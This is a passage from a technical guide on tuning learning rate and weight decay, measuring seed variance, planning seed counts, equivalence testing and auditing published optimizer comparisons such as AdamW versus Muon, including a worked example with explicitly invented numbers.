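In short runs, weight decay has little time to act. With a decay product of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, it shrinks the initial weights by less than a tenth. The loss then barely depends on the product, so B is close to zero and the interaction almost disappears. The learning-rate sweep works whether or not it holds the product fixed, but the weight-decay sweep will mostly measure noise, and the chosen value shouldn't be used in a longer run. If the comparison uses short runs, it is reasonable to leave λ at its usual value for both methods and use the tuning runs for the learning rate.

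Small datasets are a problem for a different reason. When a model sees the same text many times, weight decay mainly prevents it from memorizing that text, and the balance between growth and shrinkage no longer explains which value is best. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron et al., 2026) reports that larger models trained on repeated data need much more weight decay, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' best value of 3.2.

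A search that starts from the usual weight decay would then begin with a model that overfits. The learning-rate sweep might favour a low rate only because the model memorizes less when it learns slowly, and the weight-decay sweep would start from that poor choice. Sweeping λ first, over a range of at least 0.1 to 6.4, avoids this. Covering that range by doubling λ takes seven runs. The learning-rate sweep can follow with ηλ fixed, and then a second weight-decay sweep, because there is little evidence that the loss separates in η and ηλ when the data repeats.

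## Random seeds and the smallest difference a comparison can support

In one example from the previous section, an ordinary line search over learning rate and weight decay ended 0.005 above the best loss. In the long runs by Wen and colleagues, AdamW and Muon finished with losses 0.004 apart. Retraining a single method with a different random seed can change the loss by as much, so a researcher who sees such a gap once can't tell whether it comes from the methods or from luck. The spread of results across repeated runs of one configuration, called seed variance, limits how small a difference a comparison can support.

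### What a seed changes

The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. It may also fix which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step, and any random changes to the training examples, such as how images are cropped.

Kim and colleagues separated the effects of initial weights and data order on a language model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small disturbance was enough to cause most of the variation. Five runs are too few to rank the three numbers, but fixing the data order doesn't make training repeatable.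 *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly over eight seeds, even when only the initial weights changed.

Two runs with the same seed can also differ. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on timing, and that order affects the rounding errors. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that fixing the seed does not remove this effect. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reran two variants of Muon in four settings with the same nominal seed, and the final loss changed by up to 0.0029. That is nearly as large as the 0.003 improvement in loss that Wen and colleagues required before accepting a change. Runs on a single processor can sometimes be repeated exactly. In Xin's tests, for example, runs that stopped and resumed matched uninterrupted ones exactly.

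Training with more seeds doesn't vary the split between training and test data or the choice of tasks. It also doesn't repeat the hyperparameter search, which might select a different configuration the second time.

### Measuring the sources separately

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) made the standard early measurement of how much each source of randomness changes results, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five tasks: classifying images, dividing images into labelled regions, two language tasks with the pretrained model BERT, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to immune molecules. For each source of randomness, they trained with 200 seeds while holding the other sources fixed.

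Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the data order. The hyperparameter search was also repeated 20 times with each of three search methods, at up to 200 configurations per search. Differences in where the searches ended caused about as much variance on average as the initial weights did.

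Ideally, then, a researcher would repeat the whole procedure, including the search, and average the results. Doing this 100 times took 1,070 hours. Searching once and retraining the chosen configuration 100 times took 21 hours, 51 times less, but the 100 results are no longer independent, because they share one configuration. If a single result has variance V, and any two results have correlation ρ, the variance of their average over k runs is

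V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. With ρ = 0.5, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505V, about the same as the average of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues achieved about this precision at best when they varied only the initial weights. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, the average of 100 runs was as precise as the average of between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. Letting the seed change the data order, the dropout and the data split as well as the initial weights takes no extra compute and gives a better estimate.

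The data split matters most when the dataset is small. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) showed that averaging results over repeated splits can improve precision as much as using a larger test set. On real data, the gain from 20 splits was equivalent to using a test set up to about 11 times as large.

### Seed variance in language-model pretraining

Bouthillier and colleagues did not study pretraining, since their BERT runs all started from the same pretrained model. Several measurements now exist for language models, mostly from papers that repeated a few runs to check their main results.

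*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of variation between seeds. The paper tests whether it helps to keep groups of rows in each weight matrix at right angles to each other during training. Nearly every result is an average over three seeds, while the paper notes that other recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters used one run per method. The standard deviation of the final loss was between 0.0004 and 0.0014 for models with 360 million parameters. It was between 0.0001 and 0.0005 for models with 1.3 billion parameters on a second training mixture, so larger models may vary less.

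Other set-ups are noisier. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006 for four optimizers on a model with 125 million parameters. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training across many machines, cites the GASLoC study, in which the standard deviation reached 0.011 at 134 million parameters.

The spread also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the losses of three runs of one method differed by 0.0015 on C4, the web text used for training. The losses differed by 0.007 to 0.009 on two other collections of mostly ordinary text, and by 0.059 to 0.106 on code, mathematics and scientific papers. Seed variance measured on one test set can therefore greatly underestimate the variance on another.

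Benchmark scores also vary with the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a method that trains a model on artificial strings of brackets before ordinary text. Across three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the gain on a set of downstream tasks was consistent, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. The main experiments used single runs, so the method could have appeared to hurt or help grammar depending on the seed.

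Many papers report error bars that account only for the limited number of test questions. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the questions. Training runs can also produce occasional outliers. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites repeated pretraining runs that were broadly stable but included some outliers, which three seeds would often miss.

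### How many seeds a difference needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of one run's loss, and suppose each method gets n seeds. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, and the variances of the two averages add up. The standard error of the difference between them is therefore

σ · √(2/n)

With three seeds per method and a standard deviation across seeds of σ = 0.002, the standard error of the difference between two methods' means is 0.0016. The means of two equally good methods would then differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

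To plan an experiment, a researcher chooses the smallest difference δ worth detecting and the chance of detecting it, usually 80%. At the common 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For 80% of experiments to clear that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/n) and solving for n gives

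n ≈ 15.7 · σ² / δ²

seeds per method. Halving the difference takes four times as many seeds. The table applies the formula to the measurements above.

| Measurement | Standard deviation of the loss | Seeds per method for a difference of 0.005 | For a difference of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 360 million parameters | 0.0004 to 0.0014 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, 125 million | 0.002 to 0.006 | 3 to 23 | 1 to 2 |
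| Kim and colleagues, 300 million, little data | 0.0082 | 43 | 3 |
| GASLoC, 134 million | up to 0.011 | up to 76 | up to 5 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when that number is small, so it is sensible to add one or two seeds when it gives fewer than about ten. Nobody can estimate σ from one run, so the minimum is two even where the table has a 1.

If σ is unknown, a pilot can estimate it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten seeds for the pilot. After ten runs, the true σ probably lies between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. After four runs, it could be almost four times the estimate, in which case the experiment would need about fourteen times as many seeds as planned.

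Bouthillier and colleagues instead ask how often method A beats method B when each is trained once. They recommend accepting A as better if the evidence shows a real advantage and is consistent with A winning at least 75% of the time. If both methods have normally distributed results with the same σ, a 75% win rate corresponds to a difference of 0.95σ. They calculate that 29 runs per method are enough to detect a 75% win rate reliably, while detecting a win rate of 60% or less can take more than 500.

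In the paper's simulations, judging by a single run of each method produced false improvements about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real ones. The paper's own rule, with 50 runs, reduced these error rates to about 5% and 30%.

### Pairing seeds

Both methods can use the same seeds, so that each pair of runs starts from the same weights and sees the data in the same order. If a lucky seed helps both methods, the luck cancels when the researcher subtracts one loss from the other. With a correlation r between the paired results, the variance of the difference in one pair is 2σ²(1 − r) instead of 2σ², and the number of seeds becomes

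n ≈ 15.7 · σ² · (1 − r) / δ²

If the two methods' results under a shared seed have a correlation of r = 0.75, a paired comparison needs only a quarter as many seeds as an unpaired one. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) states that pairing works only if this correlation is positive.

Xin reports a seed noise of 0.0010 bits per byte and a standard deviation of 0.0007 for the gap between paired runs. If the 0.0010 refers to single runs, pairing halved the standard deviation of the gap, which would have been 0.0014 with independent seeds.

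Hu and colleagues published the loss for each seed, which allows a similar check. They compared their method without the right-angle constraint to versions with groups of 8 and 32 rows, at three training lengths. Pairing reduced the standard deviation of the difference in five of the six comparisons, in one case by more than half. In the sixth, with groups of 8 and the shortest training, it rose from about 0.0017 to 0.0023, which can easily happen by chance with three seeds.

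Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt because it shouldn't hurt, but with very few seeds it can hurt a little, since the spread is estimated from only n differences instead of 2n results. Researchers should choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before the runs, so that they don't pick whichever gives the narrower interval.

### Intervals from a few seeds

The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the researcher knows σ, the true standard deviation across seeds. An estimate of σ from three or four seeds is unreliable, and if the runs happen to fall close together, the interval is too narrow. Student's t-distribution corrects for this by using a larger multiplier for smaller samples.

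| Pairs of seeds | Multiplier from the t-distribution | Half-width, in standard deviations of the paired difference | How often an interval with 1.96 contains the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 92% |

Using the t-value instead of 1.96 can change a conclusion. In *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, NorMuon (a variant of Muon) beat a schedule-free version of itself on all three seeds, by 0.026, 0.015 and 0.012. The mean is 0.018, and the paper concludes that the difference is not due to noise. The interval with 1.96 runs from 0.009 to 0.026, but the t-interval runs from −0.001 to 0.036, which includes zero. NorMuon is still probably better, but the evidence is weaker than three wins out of three suggests. The evidence that the schedule-free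 version beats AdamW is stronger. Its leads were 0.036, 0.028 and 0.032, which give a t-interval of 0.022 to 0.042.

#### Four seeds out of four

In a comparison of constant and scaled weight decay, Xin retrained both methods at the smallest model size, each at its own fitted configuration and with the same four seeds. Scaled decay did better on all four, by an average of 0.0026 bits per byte, with a reported 95% interval of 0.0018 to 0.0034.

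With a standard deviation of 0.0007, the standard error is 0.0007/√4 = 0.00035. Multiplying by 3.18 gives a margin of 0.0011, so the t-interval is 0.0015 to 0.0037. The reported interval has a margin of 0.0008, which is closer to the 0.0007 from a normal distribution, so Xin probably didn't use the t-distribution. Both intervals exclude zero.

The sign test ignores the size of the gaps and counts only the wins. If the methods were equally good, each seed would be a coin toss, and the chance that all four go the same way is

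2 · (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

By this test, four wins out of four is not significant at the 5% level. It would take six out of six, which gives a p-value of 0.031. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the same data, because the four gaps were similar in size and all well away from zero. But the t-test assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, and four values are too few to confirm that.

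The data therefore support a small, real advantage for scaled decay at this size and these configurations. It is less clear that the advantage is large enough to matter, because the lower ends of both intervals are below 0.002, which Xin set before the experiment as the smallest gap of practical importance. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, about eight pairs of seeds would raise the lower end above 0.002.

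The four seeds also can't measure how much the fitted configurations would change if Xin repeated the search. Xin used one seed at each of the two larger sizes. If the gap varies by 0.0007 there too, its growth from 0.0036 to 0.0051 is only about twice the noise in a single gap, before counting errors in the fitted curves.

### Why the best run looks too good

The run with the lowest loss in a search tends to be a lucky one. If k configurations are equally good and their losses have a standard deviation of σ, the lowest loss is on average below the true mean by σ times the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

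| Equally good configurations (k) | Expected luck of the best, in units of σ | With σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0031 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.0045 |

If a team tries 50 configurations of its new method and 5 of the baseline, and all of them are equally good, the new method will appear better by (2.25 − 1.16) · σ. This difference is 0.0022 for σ = 0.002 and 0.0089 for the noisier set-up of Kim and colleagues. It is separate from the real benefit of a more thorough search.

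Equal budgets don't fully remove the problem, because the luck depends on how many configurations are nearly as good as the best. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data, using 64 configurations of each and five seeds per configuration. On one maze task, 66% of the configurations of the algorithm CRL (about 42) reached at least 90% of its best success rate, compared with 3% of GCIQL's (about 2). If the configurations in each of these groups were truly equal, luck would raise CRL's best result by about 2.2σ and GCIQL's by about 0.6σ. The researchers reduced σ by averaging the middle three of each configuration's five seed results.

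Choosing a configuration from noisy results can also mean choosing one that is actually worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses "overtuning" for cases where improving the validation score further leads to a configuration that does worse on test data.

To avoid an inflated score, a researcher should retrain the chosen configuration with seeds that the search did not use and report only the test results of those new runs. If the researcher retrains the best five configurations with three new seeds each and then picks the winner, its score is again inflated, on average by up to 1.16 · σ/√3, or about 0.67σ. The final score should then come from another set of seeds.

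Selecting lucky runs is reasonable when the goal is a good model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Results varied a lot with the initial weights, and training many seeds and selecting among them produced classifiers that also did better on the test data. If a method includes keeping the best seed, every method in the comparison should get the same number of attempts.

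### Configurations and seeds in 160,000 runs

The largest study of tuning and seeds together comes from offline policy learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on recorded behaviour, without letting the policy act during training. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, including some from simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. They tested about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, and the study took nearly a million GPU-hours.

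The ranking of BCQ and IQL reversed after tuning. Both algorithms learn from the recorded data how valuable each action is. On 49 datasets, BCQ did better when the original code was run at the published settings, or the closest available ones, and IQL did better in the tuned versions. This was true for both summary scores, the mean of the middle half of the results and the average shortfall from the policy that produced the data. The tuned versions also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

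#### Scores level off before rankings do

In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 configurations. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a group that stops searching when scores level off may report the wrong order. In the Atari games, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 configurations, but the best scores kept improving.

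Omi and colleagues then compared the variation between configurations with the variation between seeds for 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset. The variation between configurations was larger in 92% of the pairs, and in 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. Among the best 25% of configurations, the two kinds of variation were similar. The choice of configuration therefore matters far more than the seed until the search has narrowed to the best configurations, which can't be distinguished with one run each.

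To avoid rewarding lucky runs, one study scored each algorithm by the average of its best 25% of configurations instead of by its single best. The rankings from these scores and from separate runs with new seeds had a Kendall correlation of 0.94 on one summary score and 0.83 on the other, so about 3% and 8% of the pairs of algorithms changed order. However, this method penalises an algorithm that works well only in a narrow range. On the maze task, only 3% of GCIQL's configurations were close to its best, so most of its top quarter was well below what careful tuning could reach.

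#### Other choices that move the ranking

The choice of datasets mattered too, and more seeds can't correct for it. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summary scores in about 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets, about 15% of those with 20, and about 10% of those with 25.

Usually, one to three hyperparameters had most of the influence on an algorithm's score. For the Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. In continuous control, the most important hyperparameter differed between algorithms and often between datasets, so a line search there shouldn't always start with the learning rate.

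For people who can't do 25 runs, Omi and colleagues built default settings from the sweeps on other datasets. They took the best 10% of configurations on each dataset and used the median value of each hyperparameter. On 25 environments not used to choose these values, six algorithms scored an average of 0.47 with the software's own defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning. A score of 1 matches the policy that produced the data.

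### Dividing the budget

Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 configurations as a compromise and warn that more seeds can't make up for a poor search. Some researchers use all their compute for tuning. *SPICE* did this, running every configuration with a single seed, and reports its losses to two decimal places. A single seed is defensible when the gap between methods is large, but if the standard deviation is near the 0.011 seen in GASLoC, a gap of 0.01 is smaller than the noise in a single run.

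One way to divide a fixed budget is to work out the number of seeds first and give the remaining runs to the search. With 40 runs per method, if σ is 0.002 and the smallest interesting difference is 0.005, the formula gives 2.5 seeds, so five is a safe number and 35 runs remain for the search. If σ is 0.006, the formula gives 23 seeds, which leaves only 17 runs for the search and probably a poorly tuned method. In that case, it is better to try to detect a difference of 0.01, which takes about eight seeds, and to make no claim about smaller differences.

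One seed per configuration is usually enough during the search. Suppose two configurations truly differ by δ, and results vary across seeds with standard deviation σ. After one run of each, the chance of picking the worse one is Φ(−δ/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. The average loss from picking wrongly is δ times this chance, which is at most 0.24σ because the chance falls quickly as δ grows. With dozens of close candidates, the average loss can exceed σ, so it makes sense to run the best few with more seeds before choosing.

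### When a line search "matches" a grid

Suppose a researcher tunes a method with a line search and with a full grid, retrains the best configuration from each with three seeds, and finds no significant difference. This might mean that the line search is as good as the grid, or that three seeds were too few to detect a difference.

In the example at the start of this section, the line search really was worse by 0.005. With three seeds per winner, the test would almost always detect this difference if σ = 0.001. If σ = 0.006, the 95% interval extends 0.014 on either side of the observed difference, and about seven times in eight the test would miss the gap and the researcher would report that the searches matched.

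Someone who only needs a good configuration may not care whether a grid search does slightly better than a line search. If the difference is too small to detect with the available seeds, the line search gives up little and takes far fewer runs. A claim that the two searches are equally good needs a different test.

#### Choosing an equivalence margin

For an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin m before the experiment, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the difference is at least m and one of the hypothesis that it is at most −m. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the methods are equivalent within m. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and m.

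*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this test to compare two kinds of classifier that read a model's internal activations. It treats ten models as the sample and sets the margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance measured in the same study.

An equivalence test can fail even when the results look very close. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes two training methods whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.01 and two runs per method, the test gave a p-value of 0.33, so the data did not support calling the methods "on par".

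Hu and colleagues faced this problem because their main claim is that a constraint does not help. For each comparison, they report the largest improvement that the 95% interval still allows. With groups of 8 rows, this was 0.0049 at the shortest of three training lengths and 0.0003 at the longest. The shortest runs alone could have hidden a useful gain, but the longest runs rule out all but a tiny one.

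Showing equivalence takes slightly more seeds than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of success takes about

n ≈ 17.1 · σ² / m²

seeds per method. With σ = 0.002 and a margin of 0.003, that is eight.

When a line search is used in a comparison between training methods, it should match the grid search to within a margin well below the gap between the methods. If a new method leads by 0.005, a line search that matches the grid to within 0.001 can't change which method wins, but one that matches only to within 0.005 might. Showing a match to within 0.001 takes about 17 seeds for each search's winning configuration when σ is 0.001 and about 70 when σ is 0.002, or fewer if pairing helps.

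## A worked comparison, and checks for a published one

This example applies the earlier steps to a comparison with 30 training runs per method, using invented numbers. A researcher wants to know whether a new optimizer trains a language model better than AdamW. Both optimizers have a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, and both remove a fraction η · λ of each weight per step, as PyTorch's AdamW does. An earlier paper used η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 for both, so those values are the shared setting. The model, data, batch size and training length stay the same throughout.

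| Step | What changes | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | learning rate, with the decay product ηλ fixed | 7 |
| 2 | weight decay, at the best learning rate | 5 |
| 3 | learning rate again, at the new decay product | 3 |
| 4 | checks off the searched lines | 5 |
| 5 | only the seed | 10 |

A grid of seven learning rates and five weight decays would take 35 runs before any repeat.

The researcher writes down three rules before starting. Steps 2 and 3 each rerun their starting configuration with a new seed, because the winner of the previous step was probably lucky. From step 2 onwards, a change is kept only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.010 compared with the starting configuration. If the best value is at the edge of its range, the runs to extend the range are taken from step 4's budget.

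### The search

Step 1 doubles the learning rate from one run to the next and halves the weight decay, which keeps ηλ at 0.0001.

| η | λ | AdamW | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.4 | 3.528 | 3.486 |
| 0.0005 | 0.2 | 3.474 | 3.448 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 3.454 | 3.414 |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 3.439 | 3.397 |
| 0.004 | 0.025 | 3.421 | 3.412 |
| 0.008 | 0.0125 | 3.434 | 3.443 |
| 0.016 | 0.00625 | failed | 3.497 |

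The third row is the shared setting, where the new optimizer leads by 0.040. When each optimizer uses its best learning rate, 0.004 for AdamW and 0.002 for the new optimizer, the lead is 0.024. Both learning rates are well inside the range.

Step 2 varies the weight decay at those learning rates. The last two rows were not in the plan.

| ηλ | λ for AdamW | AdamW | λ for the new optimizer | New optimizer |
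|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0.00625 | 3.470 | 0.0125 | 3.450 |
| 0.00005 | 0.0125 | 3.452 | 0.025 | 3.414 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 3.430 | 0.05 | 3.405 |
| 0.0002 | 0.05 | 3.414 | 0.1 | 3.389 |
| 0.0004 | 0.1 | 3.405 | 0.2 | 3.406 |
| 0.0008 | 0.2 | 3.395 | – | not run |
| 0.0016 | 0.4 | 3.406 | – | not run |

The third row repeats the winners of step 1, and both losses are higher this time (3.430 instead of 3.421, and 3.405 instead of 3.397).

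After the five planned runs, AdamW's best weight decay is 0.1, the largest value tried. The new optimizer's best value is also 0.1, but that is inside the range tried for it. Stopping here would give the new optimizer a lead of 0.016. One more AdamW run, at 0.2, cuts the lead to 0.006, and in another, at 0.4, the loss rises again.

The researcher takes these two runs from step 4, so AdamW gets three checks there instead of five and its total stays at 30. Taking them from step 5 would widen the final interval, and step 3 needs all of its runs because AdamW's decay product is now eight times what it was when the researcher chose the learning rate.

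In step 3, the researcher halves and doubles each method's learning rate at its new decay product.

| Learning rate | AdamW (ηλ = 0.0008) | New optimizer (ηλ = 0.0002) |
|---|---|---|
| half the current value | 3.411 | 3.410 |
| current value | 3.403 | 3.397 |
| twice the current value | 3.406 | 3.401 |

Neither method changes its learning rate. Step 4 tries two diagonal moves and some hyperparameters that no line has covered.

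| Change | AdamW | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| none (mean of two earlier runs) | 3.399 | 3.393 |
| η and ηλ both doubled | 3.413 | 3.406 |
| η halved, ηλ doubled | 3.405 | 3.415 |
| warmup twice as long | 3.403 | 3.399 |
| limit on gradient size doubled | not run | 3.391 |
| longer memory for past gradients | not run | 3.402 |

Doubling the gradient limit improves the new optimizer's result by only 0.002, far below the threshold, so the researcher keeps the original limit. The researcher didn't run the last two checks on AdamW, so it could still be slightly under-tuned, and the write-up should mention this.

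### Fresh seeds and the claim

The final configurations are η = 0.004 and λ = 0.2 for AdamW, and η = 0.002 and λ = 0.1 for the new optimizer. The researcher trains each with ten seeds that the search did not use and measures the test loss. Earlier runs had shown no correlation between the two optimizers' results under a shared seed, so the researcher decided in advance not to pair the seeds.

| | AdamW | New optimizer |
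|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 3.402 | 3.396 |
| Standard deviation | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Lowest | 3.390 | 3.383 |
| Highest | 3.415 | 3.408 |

The tuned gap is 0.006. Its standard error is 0.008 · √(2/10) = 0.0036, and the multiplier from the t-distribution for two groups of ten is 2.10, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.0015 to 0.0135. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.006 would take about 28 seeds per method. That is 36 more runs in total, more than either method has had so far.

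The data support this claim:

> On this model, with this data, batch size and training length, the new optimizer's loss was 0.040 lower than AdamW's when both used η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 (one run each). After we tuned each method with 20 runs, the new optimizer's loss was 0.006 lower (95% interval −0.0015 to 0.0135, ten new seeds per method). We can't tell which method is better after tuning.

These results do not support the claim that the new optimizer outperforms AdamW. Most of the 0.040 difference came from a shared setting that suited AdamW poorly, and the interval for the remaining 0.006 includes zero.

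These results also do not support the claim that the two optimizers perform equally well. An equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which runs from −0.0002 to 0.0122, so the researcher could call the methods equivalent only with a margin above 0.0122, about twice the measured gap.

The search is also useful to a team that now runs AdamW at the shared setting. Changing AdamW's learning rate and weight decay lowers the loss by about 0.05, more than the 0.040 reduction from switching optimizers and keeping the old values.

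### Seven checks

Readers of a published comparison see only what the researchers chose to report. The table lists the details to look for and how to interpret the result if any of these details are missing.

| Check | Evidence to look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who tuned the baseline | a search for the baseline on the same model and data, or a configuration that people really use for that task | Treat the result as an untuned gap, which tuning could shrink or reverse. |
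| Runs per method | the number of configurations for each method, including pilots and abandoned runs | Unequal effort may explain the lead. |
| Ranges and edges | every value tried and every value selected, for both methods | A better configuration may lie outside the range, which matters most for the baseline. |
| Data that chose the winner | validation data for every choice, and test data only at the end | The scores are probably too good, especially for the method with more configurations. |
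| Fresh seeds | several new runs of each final configuration, with their spread | A gap about the size of normal seed variance is not evidence. |
| Training length | the same amount of data or time, finished schedules, and hyperparameters tuned or checked at that length | The order may change by the end of training, or with retuning at full length. |
| Wording of the claim | the model size, data, batch size, training length and tuning budget | Read the claim as covering only the conditions in the experiments. |

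A result can still be correct when evidence is missing, and the missing evidence matters less if the gap is large or if the problem would have favoured the baseline. If time is short, the baseline's configuration is the best thing to check first. In the invented comparison, it accounted for about 0.034 of the 0.040 gap, several times the seed noise.

### The checks on two papers

Akhtar and colleagues' comparison of AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image classifiers does well on most of the checks. Of each method's 23 configurations per task, 12 were in the first grid, 6 extended the ranges, and 5 tested low and high learning rates and high weight decays. The selected learning rates were inside the searched range for both methods on every task. Weight decay is less clear, because AdamW's selected value was 0.45 on both image tasks and a reader would want to know whether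 the search went higher.

The comparison is weaker on training length, because the search runs were a fifth as long as the final ones (1,000 steps against 5,000 for the language models), and the best weight decay in particular tends to change with length.

The claim "Muon beats AdamW" also needs a qualifier, because the result depends on whether the methods get the same amount of data or the same training time. For the same amount of data, Muon had a lower validation loss, averaged over the run, on all four tasks. For the same training time, AdamW was 3% to 7% better on the two language models, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in the implementation tested. Akhtar and colleagues report both results and don't claim that the ranking by time holds for larger models or faster code.

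They also estimated how much worse a user with fewer runs would do. One configuration drawn at random from the 23 gave an expected loss 13.7% above the best in the set for Muon and 7.5% above it for AdamW. With ten configurations, both figures were below 1%. Muon's lead on the language models was only 3% to 4%, so someone who can do only one run might not see it.

Bright-Thonney and colleagues, who introduced the Sven optimizer, handled their data better than their tuning. They chose configurations by validation loss and reported paired differences on separate test data, with intervals from the t-distribution. The separate test data proved useful on the small language model, where the optimizers ranked differently on validation and test data. They seem to have used the same fixed seeds for the search and the final comparison, so the final results may still reflect some luck from the search.

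They tuned their 14 baselines mainly over the learning rate, which could favour Sven, whose search covered three hyperparameters.

Their wording is mostly modest. They call Sven "competitive" and "never unambiguously the best". They also left a GPT-2 trial out of the main results because they had not tuned the hyperparameters and had run only one seed. But they claim that "Sven matches AdamW" on the small language model without stating a margin for equality.

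Even a careful paper's title can go further than its evidence. Xin's title states that the tuned advantage of scaled weight decay "grows with model size", but in the limitations section Xin warns against extending that trend beyond the largest model tested. Comparisons can also leave out batch size. Dang and colleagues found that the order of optimizers did not hold across batch sizes in their experiments, and they point out that several established benchmarks, including AlgoPerf and the study by Wen and colleagues, rank optimizers without testing for this.

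### Published guidance

*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) is a widely available guide to tuning, hosted by Google. Three of its five authors also worked on the comparison by Choi and colleagues, so the two are not independent support for the same advice. Google presents the guide as a living document, but its citation still refers to version 1.0 from 2023, which predates Muon.

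The chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure, such as the choice of optimizer in a comparison of optimizers. Nuisance hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, need separate tuning for each optimizer to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so every conclusion holds only for that value. Batch size is fixed in the worked comparison, so the claim has to state the batch size.

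The chapter also recommends widening a search when its best point is near the boundary, and rerunning the best configuration to measure seed variance. It warns that a repeated search might select different hyperparameter values, a variation that the ten fresh seeds in the worked comparison don't measure.

Godbole and colleagues wrote their guide to help people build better models, so they advise adopting a change that probably helps, without waiting for certainty, if the gain is worth the added complexity. By that standard, a team could reasonably switch to the new optimizer in the worked comparison, since it is more likely to be better than worse. A paper claiming that the new optimizer is better in general would need stronger evidence.

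The appendix *Learning rate* gives rough rules for which of Adam's hyperparameters to tune:

| Runs in the search | Hyperparameters to tune |
|---|---|
| fewer than 10 | learning rate |
| 10 to 25 | learning rate and β₁, the memory of the gradient average |
| 25 or more | learning rate, β₁ and ε |
| many more than 25 | learning rate, β₁, ε and β₂, the memory of the squared-gradient average |

These rules are for Adam, so they leave out AdamW's weight decay. The worked comparison used 20 search runs per method, mostly to tune learning rate and weight decay, and left β₁ at its default. That seems sensible for AdamW on a language model, but the guide doesn't settle the question.

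#### Conference checklists

Conferences use checklists to help reviewers judge whether results are reproducible. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its 2026 checklist how they chose their hyperparameters, what their error bars measure, and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more compute than the reported experiments. AAAI (2025) is more specific about tuning in the checklist for its 2026 artificial-intelligence conference, which requires authors to state the number and range of values they tried for each hyperparameter and how they picked the final one.

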